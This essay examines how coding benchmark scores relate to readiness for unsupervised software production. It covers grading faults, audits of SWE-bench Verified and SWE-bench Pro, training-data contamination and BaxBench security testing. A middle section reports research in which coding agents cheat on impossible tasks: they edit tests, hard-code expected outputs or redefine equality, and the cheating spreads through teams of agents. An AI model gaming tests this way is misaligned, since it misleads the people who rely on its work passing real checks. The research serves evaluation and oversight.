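# Coding benchmark results and readiness for unsupervised software production

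## What coding benchmarks measure and what unsupervised production asks for

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic way of grading the answers. Researchers give each task to an AI system, run its code against tests, and report the share of tasks on which the code passed. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and firms use the scores to decide which coding tools to adopt and how far to trust those tools.

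Unsupervised production means putting AI-written code into service without a person reading or approving it first, though automatic checks may still run. A benchmark score is relevant to deciding whether to do this, but only through a chain of inferences, any of which can fail.

### How a benchmark produces a score

Early graders compared the text of a generated program with a reference answer, which works badly because many different programs can do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for running the program instead. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 short hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. It measures functional correctness, or whether the code does what the task asks, which in practice means whether it passes the tests someone wrote for it. Chen and colleagues ran the programs in a sandbox,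 an isolated environment with almost no network access, because generated code is often wrong and running it is a security risk.

Later benchmarks moved from short exercises to existing software. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users of these projects report bugs or request features in "issues", and developers respond with proposed changes called "pull requests". The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human-written change, called the reference patch, and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of these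 tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and selected 500 for a cleaner subset (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

One short example from the 500 comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Its function kernS turns text into a formula. A user reported that kernS crashes on "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it uses a variable before giving it a value.

1. The agent, a model that works in steps with tools such as a shell and an editor, receives the text of the issue and the whole project as it stood before the repair. It does not see the tests that will decide its grade, which is why researchers call them hidden tests.
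2. The agent looks for the fault, edits the files and stops. Its edits form a patch.
3. The grading program sets up a clean copy of the old project in an isolated environment, adds the tests from the human pull request and applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit the files even after an automatic repair, the attempt scores zero.
4. The grading program runs the tests and looks up the results of two groups. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human repair and passed after it; here, one of them requires that kernS now return the formula 2x/(x−1) for the text in the report. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human repair. They are there to catch a regression, a change that breaks behaviour that worked before.
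5. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. A missing result counts as a failure.

In the original SWE-bench, the median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, and the reference patch changes about 15 lines. So often only one test checks the requested behaviour. One test can still catch a plausible mistake. Jimenez and colleagues describe a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, where a section of the output was wrong when a certain setting was on. The model rewrote the right function but treated the setting as always on, and a test with the setting off exposed the error.

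The new tests and the existing tests catch different failures. In *Beyond Pass@k*, which introduces the CodeBench evaluation framework, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's agent Claude Code once on each of five tasks from the astronomy library Astropy. One patch passed every test. Two broke none of the existing tests (644 in one case) but did not deliver the requested behaviour. The remaining two failed the new tests and broke 5 and 7 existing ones. On average about 80% of the hidden tests passed, but the agent solved one task in five, which shows why the share of tests passed and the share of tasks solved are not interchangeable. Five tasks are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the set-up kept the agent from running any tests of its own.

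### One attempt or many

Language models choose their output partly at random, so a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The measure pass@1 is the share of tasks solved when one attempt per task counts. For pass@k, k attempts count and a single success among them is enough. Chen and colleagues estimate it by making n attempts at each task, counting the c attempts that pass, and averaging this quantity over all tasks:

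pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n all fail. If a model passes 3 of 10 attempts at a task, its pass@1 on that task is 0.30 and its pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71.

A pass@k score for more than one attempt assumes that someone can tell a good attempt from the bad ones. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result when an "oracle" that already knows the tests picks the best attempt. One of their models solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each, and 77.5% when it made 100 attempts and the researchers used the hidden tests to pick among them. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%. Making 100 attempts therefore added about 40 percentage points with the hidden tests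 and about 7 without them.

In unsupervised production, nobody chooses among a model's solutions, and there are no hidden tests for a change that no human has yet made. A program that chooses automatically may help, but then the relevant number is the success rate with that program, and a poor one can make results worse. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review that includes new experiments, Kadam (2026) had models write several solutions per task and let a program choose one, giving weight to a code analyser's warnings. For two of Google's open Gemma models, correctness on the hidden tests fell as the number of solutions rose.

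For this reason, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, treat single-attempt pass@1 as closest to what users of coding tools experience. Jiang and colleagues likewise note that an engineer runs an agent once on a task and needs it to work. But "reliability@k", their proposed replacement for pass@k, doesn't quite measure that. It applies the formula above to whole runs of an agent, so with k = 5 it still gives the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds. They also correctly identify a mistake in CodeBench itself, where the code used the number of unit tests in place of the number of attempts. As a result, a single failed submission that passes 4 of its 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976.

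Even pass@1 doesn't show how consistently a model solves each task, because it is an average. A score of 50% could come from a model that always solves the same half of the tasks, or from one that solves every task half the time. The first model could be used without supervision on the half it solves, if its owner knew which tasks those were. *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?* (2026) uses pass^k for the chance that all k attempts pass, a stricter measure that separates the two cases. For the task with 3 passing attempts out of 10, pass^3 is 1/120, under one per cent. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, gave seven leading models five runs at each of 100 tasks that practising engineers had written for large, unfamiliar codebases. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. Pigott chose the tasks because they were hard for current models, so the figure doesn't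 estimate performance on everyday work, but it is evidence against treating a pass rate as a list of tasks a model can reliably do.

### Three degrees of supervision

How much a given failure rate matters depends on what happens to a change after the agent has finished it.

Traditionally, a person reads every change. If the reader is careful, a wrong patch wastes little more than the reader's time. However, Seemann (2026), a programmer, acknowledges in the essay *Releasing AI-generated software* that reading code was never a foolproof way to find errors. It is therefore fair to judge unread code against the code that people read and release today, which also contains faults.

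Alternatively, a person can set the rules and leave the decisions to automatic checks. In a July 2026 post that Seemann quotes, the programmer and author Robert C. Martin wrote that he reads none of the code his agents produce. He surrounds them with tests, quality measures and other constraints, which leaves him with "very high confidence in the code they produce". His claim of readiness rests on these checks, not on a benchmark score, though Seemann notes that he has since walked back part of the approach. Osmani (2026) argues in *The Code Nobody Reads* that not every line needs a human reader, but every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it. Production is supervised if that person approves each change, even without reading the code, but unsupervised if the approval is a standing rule. Some companies already work near the border between the two. Anthropic's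 Claude Code team has Claude write roughly 90% of the code and holds that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

At the far end nobody checks at all. Someone asks for a program, sees that it seems to work and puts it online.

If 90 of 100 changes are correct, 10 faulty changes go into service when there are no checks, and 3 do when automatic checks stop the other 7. A benchmark can estimate the 10 but not the 7, because its hidden tests are not the checks that a company has. For a new change, a company has its existing tests, which correspond to the pass-to-pass group, plus any new tests that someone writes, often the agent itself. The company lacks an equivalent of the fail-to-pass group, written by a person who had already solved the problem. Two of the five Astropy patches would have passed the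 existing tests and gone into service without fixing the reported problem.

### Three claims people make from scores

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, and 29.3% on FrontierCode, a Cognition benchmark that grades code by production standards, according to The Decoder. People could cite the first score to argue for readiness for unsupervised production and the second to argue against it. It helps to distinguish the claims that people use such scores to support.

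Some people infer from a low benchmark score that coding agents are not ready to work unsupervised. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) announces a harder version of the benchmark, on which the best model scored 45.5%. It describes software engineering by agents as "far from solved", with failures that still require people to intervene. Cognition bases that judgement on its experience building and selling the coding agent Devin, and offers the benchmark as a way to measure how far agents still have to go.

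Others argue that a high score does indicate readiness. In a careful version of this argument, Brand and Denain (2025) wrote that near-perfect results on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own. The leading system has since reached that level, with a score of 97.00% as of 1 September 2026, according to Kadam. But the claim is modest in scope. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about 90% of the tasks, and nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. The evidence has also weakened. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's own audit found that models had seen tasks and solutions in training and that many tests reject correct answers.

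Scores can also be used just to rank models. This requires less of a benchmark, because a fault that affects all models equally doesn't change their order. But the order often depends on the benchmark. In a table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition's model SWE-2 comes first of seven on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, with 92.8% against 89.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On version 4, SWE-2 gets 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra 57.9%. Small leads may be noise. Pigott found no statistically significant gap between the top two models, which scored 67.3% and 63.7%. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. In 2024 OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4's score on a small version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. Finally, a ranking doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a particular job. Even the best model on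 a list may be unfit for unsupervised production, though the fifth-best may be adequate if the job is easy enough.

### Why a low score and a high score do not weigh the same

Code is ready for service only if it does what its users need, so a low score on a valid test of that behaviour can rule out readiness. A high score is not enough to establish readiness, because code can pass the test and still be unfit for other reasons.

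A low score is evidence that a model isn't ready for unsupervised work only if the tests are valid and the tasks resemble that work. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look worse than it is. A poor result on Pigott's benchmark, where the median change is 471 lines and the projects are unfamiliar, is weak evidence about whether an agent can update a date format unattended. People who cite low scores as proof that all AI-written code must be read tend to overlook this difference in tasks.

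If the grader never rejects a correct solution, the share of changes that meet every requirement for production cannot be higher than the share that pass the tests. Each further requirement can lower that share but not raise it. Suppose 90% of an agent's changes pass valid functional tests and 80% are secure. The share that are both is between 70% and 80%, but the two figures alone don't determine where in that range. Some benchmarks therefore test both properties on the same code. BaxBench, for example, tests whether newly written server programs work and also runs attacks against them.

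Benchmark developers have warned against treating a necessary condition, passing the tests, as a sufficient one. Jimenez and colleagues wrote in 2023 that tests alone are "insufficient to guarantee reliable performance", because generated code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than human code. Jiang and colleagues address deployment more explicitly, writing that a leaderboard that combines reliability with security "could be misread as certifying" that an agent with a passing score produces secure code in general. They want companies to keep up security audits, static analysis and penetration testing (hired attacks on one's own system) before such code goes into production. Their experiments are small and mostly synthetic, but the warning holds regardless of their results because any finite set of tests has limited coverage.

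Between a score and readiness for unsupervised production there are, then, at least five links:

- The grading has to be valid. A false pass, a wrong solution that the grader accepts, inflates the score; a false fail, a correct solution that it rejects, depresses it; and contamination, the presence of tasks or solutions in the training data, can raise it without any gain in skill.
- The code has to be secure, which means that it withstands inputs chosen by someone who wants to misuse it. Ordinary functional tests contain few such inputs.
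- The people responsible for the project have to find the code acceptable. A maintainer may refuse a working patch because it duplicates existing functions or ignores the project's conventions.
- The code has to last. Most benchmarks grade one change and throw the result away, while real software goes through hundreds of changes, each built on the ones before.
- The program has to be reliable in use, under the inputs and loads it actually meets and in the proportions in which it meets them. A benchmark's sandbox keeps a faulty program away from networks and real data, and in production that protection is mostly gone.

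## What a passing functional test suite establishes

A passing test suite shows that a program gave the expected results on the suite's inputs, in the environment where the tests ran. Correctness covers every input the program is supposed to handle. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 33 studies of the inference from passing tests to correctness. They conclude that the inference depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether the expected results are right, and whether the tests ran properly.

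### How a grader errs in each direction

SWE-bench Verified contains clear cases of both kinds of grading error. One false pass involves the algebra library SymPy. A user reported that creating the ordinary point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation off caused a crash with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". With evaluation off, SymPy's check for imaginary numbers flagged every number as imaginary. The human-written fix corrected the check. An agent called CodeStory instead made SymPy skip the check whenever evaluation was off, which fixes the reported crash and passes the hidden tests but also lets SymPy accept a point with an imaginary coordinate. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, exposed the mistake with one extra test that tries to create such a point.

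An example of a false fail comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The task in the issue is to make the diagrams take account of type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' solution happened to include a new helper function, get_annotation, and their test file imports it by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. As OpenAI points out, many valid solutions therefore fail with an import error before any diagrams are tested.

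Incorrect patches can pass the tests and correct ones can fail because developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm their own change, and have no reason to think about how someone else might have made it, rightly or wrongly. Wu and colleagues cite a set of 177 correct patches, 45 of which differ from the developers' code, some because they change the code in a different place.

Errors can also come from the software that runs the tests and records their results. OpenAI warned in 2024 that a badly configured environment can make tests fail regardless of the solution. A program that misreads the test log can also record the wrong verdict. Wu and colleagues report that 79 verdicts on SWE-bench Verified changed when the developers of UTBoost, an earlier project to improve SWE-bench's grading, corrected the log reader.

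### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. In an audit published on 23 February 2026, it examined the 138 tasks (27.6% of the 500) that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they flagged. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

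In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they enforced implementation details that the issue does not ask for, as in the Pylint case. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for functionality that the description leaves out. For example, one human change to SymPy fixed three reported problems. The benchmark task describes only one of them but uses the tests for all three, so models often fix the problem described and still fail. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

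The 59.4% is the share of audited tasks that engineers judged to have flawed tests, and the audit covered only tasks that had given o3 trouble. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, incorrectly presents it as the share of o3's failures that test flaws caused. The figure represents 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or about 16% of all 500 tasks in the set. That 16% is a minimum, since the other 362 tasks were not audited. Wu and colleagues similarly point out that a sample of failures can show how tests go wrong, but estimating a rate for the whole benchmark takes a representative sample.

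The choice of sample also limited which faults OpenAI could find. When a wrong patch passes a weak test, the model appears to solve the task, so the task never enters a sample of failures. The audit is therefore good evidence that SWE-bench Verified understated what models could do on some tasks, but it provides very little evidence of how many wrong patches passed the tests.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

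In the same February post, OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. Its tasks are longer and cover several programming languages, and its makers added requirements and interfaces to the descriptions so that solvers would have less to guess. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The audit appears to date from June 2026 or later, because the 80.3% it cites matches Claude Fable 5's score.

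An automatic filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed. In one, agents built on OpenAI's Codex examined each task several times and a researcher made the final judgement. The agents could read the project's code and run its tests. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The two reviews overlapped on the type of fault in 74% of cases. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

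Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages are shares of the whole public set. OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Three of them mainly make correct work fail: tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit something the tests require, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. The fourth type, low-coverage tests, lets incomplete work pass because the tests check too little of the requested feature. Low-coverage tests were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent-assisted review and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Subtracting them leaves 23% to 25% of tasks with faults that lower the score, so "30% broken" does not mean that 30% of the score is unearned. However, the audit may undercount low-coverage tests, because its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts and a false pass leaves no such record.

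OpenAI competes on these leaderboards, but others have found much the same. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an independent audit of the whole set, which estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow. In May 2026, Datacurve compared SWE-bench Pro with its own benchmark, DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve has an interest in the comparison and its judge can make mistakes, but drawing tasks at random avoids the bias of looking only at failures.

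Error rates like these do not shift every score the same way. If a share p of a model's patches is correct, the score it gets is

score = 0.76 × p + 0.085 × (1 − p)

A model that is right 10% of the time would score about 15%, and one that is right 80% of the time would score about 63%. The grading errors cancel out at a true rate of roughly 26%. Faulty grading raises the scores of models below that rate and lowers the scores of models above it. Broken tests alone therefore make high scores too low, so critics who cite them as proof that high scores are inflated would have to show that something else is raising those scores.

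Some in the field have responded by asking for more disclosure. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail, including checks for leaks, the hidden requirements that tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The research group Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark.

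### Looking for wrong patches that pass

To count false passes, researchers have to run more tests on patches that passed. Wang and colleagues did this with 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, which runs only the test files that the human pull request changed. When they ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

They then had a language model write tests meant to give different results for the agent's patch and the reference patch. For 260 of the 877 patches, at least one test did so. An issue may allow both behaviours, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They found 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 are wrong. Another 23 patches had failed the developers' tests but did not show up in this comparison, which brings the total to 97,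 or 11% of all passing patches. Counting these 97 as correct inflated the agents' scores by about 6 points. If the undecided patches are all wrong too, the share is about 31%.

More careful reading might not settle the undecided cases. In an older experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers assessed 189 machine-written patches, with five judgements per patch. All five judgements agreed for only 118 patches.

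*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger collection of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. It used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in two stages.

1. The model wrote tests for code that the reference patch affects but the existing tests never run.
2. It then wrote deliberately faulty versions of the reference patch that still passed, and new tests to catch them.

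The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth. One Django task involved passing a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used only a text password, so it missed 25 patches that would fail with a numeric one.

Adding tests to a fixed set of patches can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, whether the new tests are good or bad, so a lower score does not by itself show that the rejected patches are wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that in 53 of them the new tests required some peculiarity of the reference patch. They corrected those tests before reporting the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%, so the result does not depend on the corrections. The researchers also examined 100 rejected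 patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete repairs.

The stronger tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues conclude that a benchmark can be hard for models and still have weak tests. That seems right, but they drew the 150 tasks from those at least one system had passed, so the drop on the whole benchmark would be smaller.

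Judging by the two studies, somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of the patches from systems available by the end of 2025 that counted as solved on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. The table lists these faults alongside those that lower scores.

| Fault in the grading | Effect on the score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand an unstated name or detail | Too low | 35.5% of the 138 audited Verified tasks (OpenAI) |
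| Tests cover functions the description omits | Too low | 18.8% of the same tasks (OpenAI) |
| Tests check too little of the requested feature | Too high | 4.1% or 9.4% of Pro tasks (OpenAI) |
| Grader skips some of the project's own tests | Too high | 7.8% of passing Verified patches (Wang and colleagues) |
| Stronger tests expose wrong patches | Too high | 15% to 20% of passing Verified patches (Yu and colleagues) |
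| Program misreads the test log | Either way | 79 changed verdicts on Verified (Wu and colleagues) |

### Contamination

Wu and colleagues stress that contamination needs a separate check, because a score can be inflated if the model's training data included the task, even when the tests are sound. Using a brand-new task to avoid this doesn't ensure that its tests are adequate.

OpenAI first noticed that models had seen benchmark material in training when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task, over as many as 15 turns, to see what they could recall. GPT-5.2 reproduced one reference patch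 from a short snippet of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, gave details of the description and the change, including line numbers. OpenAI published these as examples, without a count, so they prove exposure but do not measure how much it raised the models' scores.

The leading system scored 97.00% on SWE-bench Verified, failing 15 tasks. If the 82 flawed tasks from OpenAI's audit are still in the set, it passed at least 67 of them, though OpenAI had called them "extremely difficult or impossible" to solve, even for the most capable model or human. A score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro means passing 587 tasks, but the agent-assisted review classed all but 531 as broken. At least 56 passes were therefore on tasks classed as broken, and low-coverage tests can explain only about 30 of them. A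 model can sometimes guess a hidden requirement from a project's conventions, but at least for SWE-bench Verified, it is more plausible that the model had seen much of the answer before than that it guessed so often. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's February probes found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much models recall about SWE-bench Verified tasks. They showed models fragments of an issue, without the project's files, and had human experts judge whether the answers contained details missing from the fragments. Every model they tested showed some recall on more than 65% of tasks. That figure includes naming the right file, which a model could do from general knowledge of a famous project. Recall of the patch or the tests themselves, which is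 much harder to explain by general knowledge, appeared in more than 18% of tasks.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also disguised the projects. Their software rewords the issue, renames files and functions, reorders definitions and rewrites the code near the fault, while keeping its behaviour the same. A class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. Four models then solved 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points fewer tasks, and renaming lowered scores the most. To check whether the disguise made the work harder, they applied it to tasks from after the models' release. The success rate on those tasks held steady, although the agents needed more steps. This is good evidence that familiarity with the projects raises scores. The gain from familiarity is also the part of the score least likely to carry over to a company's private code, which no model has seen. The models tested were mostly small or older,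 such as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.1, so the size of the effect may differ for the leading models.

Evidence of memorisation on newer benchmarks is mixed. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that passing solutions to its tasks shared roughly a third to a half of their added lines with the reference patches, which does not look like copying. *E2E-SWE* (2026), which has agents build whole programs that are already public, looked for runs of 12 code tokens (words and symbols) that also occur in the original. Such runs made up more than half of the generated code on 24 to 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and on no tasks for eight other models. Memorisation evidently varies a great deal between models, so a benchmark may be contaminated for only some of them.

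### Agents that satisfy the tests without doing the task

A pass rate alone does not show why a false pass occurred. The agent may have made a mistake that the tests missed, or it may have tried to pass the tests without solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents pass tests by cheating. It alters tests from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, so that they contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, one expected result is wrong, for example 5 where the right answer is 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests demand both 4 and 5. The instructions tell the agent to follow the written task, to stop and explain if a test is flawed, and not to change the tests. An agent that follows these instructions always fails, so an agent's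 pass rate is its cheating rate. For the SWE-bench tasks, *ImpossibleBench* also excludes any altered test that the reference patch or an empty patch could pass.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It cheated on only 2.9% of one-off LiveCodeBench problems, so the rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that returned the expected answer for a particular test, or that counted how often a function had run and changed its result accordingly. A few redefined equality so that every comparison came out true.

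The conditions mattered as much as the model:

- With a looser prompt that said only to implement the task and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. The strict prompt brought this down to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks wording made less difference, with 66% under a looser prompt and 54% under the strict one.
- Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents then also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Read-only tests restored that performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but not from writing code for particular tests.
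- An explicit option to stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

These rates are for impossible tasks. Most real tests do not contradict the task, so the rates do not measure the share of ordinary passes that are fraudulent. However, OpenAI's audits of well-known projects show that wrong tests are not rare.

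Newer models still cheat under some conditions, and the behaviour can spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could submit correct code and fail, report the test, or cheat by writing code to pass the test, which the rules forbade. Among agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

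Vaid found that a single sentence in the teams' instructions caused the increase. Under that rule, any submission counted as accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

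Cheats influenced other agents even when a reviewer caught them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled "rejected". One explanation is that agents learn a working method from the record. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). This difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents in these networks kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent.

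Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating is therefore not inevitable, though Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem contained a faulty test. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. The experiments show that cheating can spread quickly under these conditions, but they do not measure how often a first cheat occurs in a working company.

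### When the tests are the only check

Someone who reads each patch may catch a false pass, and a maintainer may refuse a patch for reasons no test covers. In unsupervised production with tests as the gate, every patch that passes goes into service. The owner then needs to know what share of accepted patches are wrong, which depends on the agent as well as the tests. The same tests give much weaker assurance on work that is hard for the agent. With Datacurve's error rates, about 3% of accepted patches would be wrong if the agent is right 80% of the time, 10% if it is right half the time, and 31% if it is right 20% of the time.

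Repeated attempts make it more likely that a wrong patch will pass the tests. Suppose an agent cannot solve a task, and each wrong patch has an 8.5% chance of passing. After ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 59%. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure is probably lower, but an agent that keeps trying until the tests pass still has more chances to produce a wrong patch that they miss.

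A test that has guided an agent's work is weaker evidence about the result than one the agent never saw. Wu and colleagues summarise an experiment on 449 repair tasks in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote patches and another program generated tests that the agent could use. Of the 229 patches that passed the generated tests, 50 failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the agent used the test results to revise its failing patches, 251 passed the generated tests, and 64 of those failed the hidden ones. Revision therefore added a net 22 patches that passed the generated tests, 14 of which failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, revision also added a net 22, of which 13 failed the hidden tests. Both models are old, and current ones may do better.

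Because of that difference, a benchmark score is limited evidence about unsupervised production. SWE-bench hides the deciding tests from the agent, and Zhong and colleagues found almost no successful cheating when tests were hidden. Programmers usually keep tests in the same project as the code, where an agent can read and often edit them. A company that releases any code that passes its tests has in practice adopted as policy the sentence that raised cheating in Vaid's experiments.

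## Attacking newly generated applications to test their security

Functional tests contain few of the inputs an attacker would try, so researchers have to attack programs to measure their security. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) attacked complete applications that models had written from scratch.

### How BaxBench works

BaxBench tests backends, the part of a web application that runs on a server, keeps the data and answers users' requests. Vero and colleagues chose backends because most web software depends on them, they take several functions and files to get right, and strangers can send them requests. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, such as a login service, a forum and a product catalogue. A model has to build each one in 14 frameworks (ready-made toolkits for writing servers, such as FastAPI for Python), for a total of 392 tasks.

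1. The model receives a description of the application and a formal specification of its endpoints, the addresses to which users' software sends requests. It then writes the whole backend.
2. The grading program starts the backend in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and database.
3. Functional tests send ordinary requests and check the replies.
4. Exploits written by security experts attack the running backend. An exploit is an input or series of requests that makes a program do something its owner must not allow. The grading program can also inspect the container's files, database and use of resources for signs that an attack worked.
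5. Each successful exploit counts under its entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. BaxBench covers 13 of these types.

One scenario is a calculator that takes an arithmetic expression as text and returns the result. In Python, the shortest solution is the built-in function eval, which runs any text as code. Given "2*(3+4)", eval returns 14, and the backend passes every functional test because those tests send only arithmetic. But an attacker can send text that loads Python's operating-system module and runs a command, for example to copy the server's passwords or delete its files. A safe calculator gives the same results for arithmetic, but it reads the expression piece by piece and accepts only numbers and operators.

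BaxBench's main measure, which it calls sec_pass@1, is the secure pass rate: the share of all tasks whose solution passes the functional tests and also the security tests. It is the product of two numbers:

secure pass rate = share of programs that work × share of working programs that no exploit breaks

Security alone would be a misleading measure. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that a backend that never starts cannot be attacked, so counting programs without a detected weakness would give credit to broken ones.

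For unsupervised production, the share of working programs that are successfully exploited deserves separate attention, because good functional tests will catch most broken backends but not these programs.

### Scores in 2025 and since

In 2025, OpenAI's o1 wrote working backends for 62% of the tasks, more than any other model, but its backends were both correct and secure for only 31%. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest rate of correct and secure backends, at 37%. On average, exploits succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. Models did worse in less popular frameworks. Vero and colleagues also ran an agent on 351 of the tasks, but the gains were marginal.

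Models have since improved a good deal. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) quotes the BaxBench leaderboard as of 4 October 2026. There, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, wrote a correct backend on 86.2% of the tasks and a correct and secure one on 56.1%. So about 35% of its working programs were exploitable, compared with half for o1.

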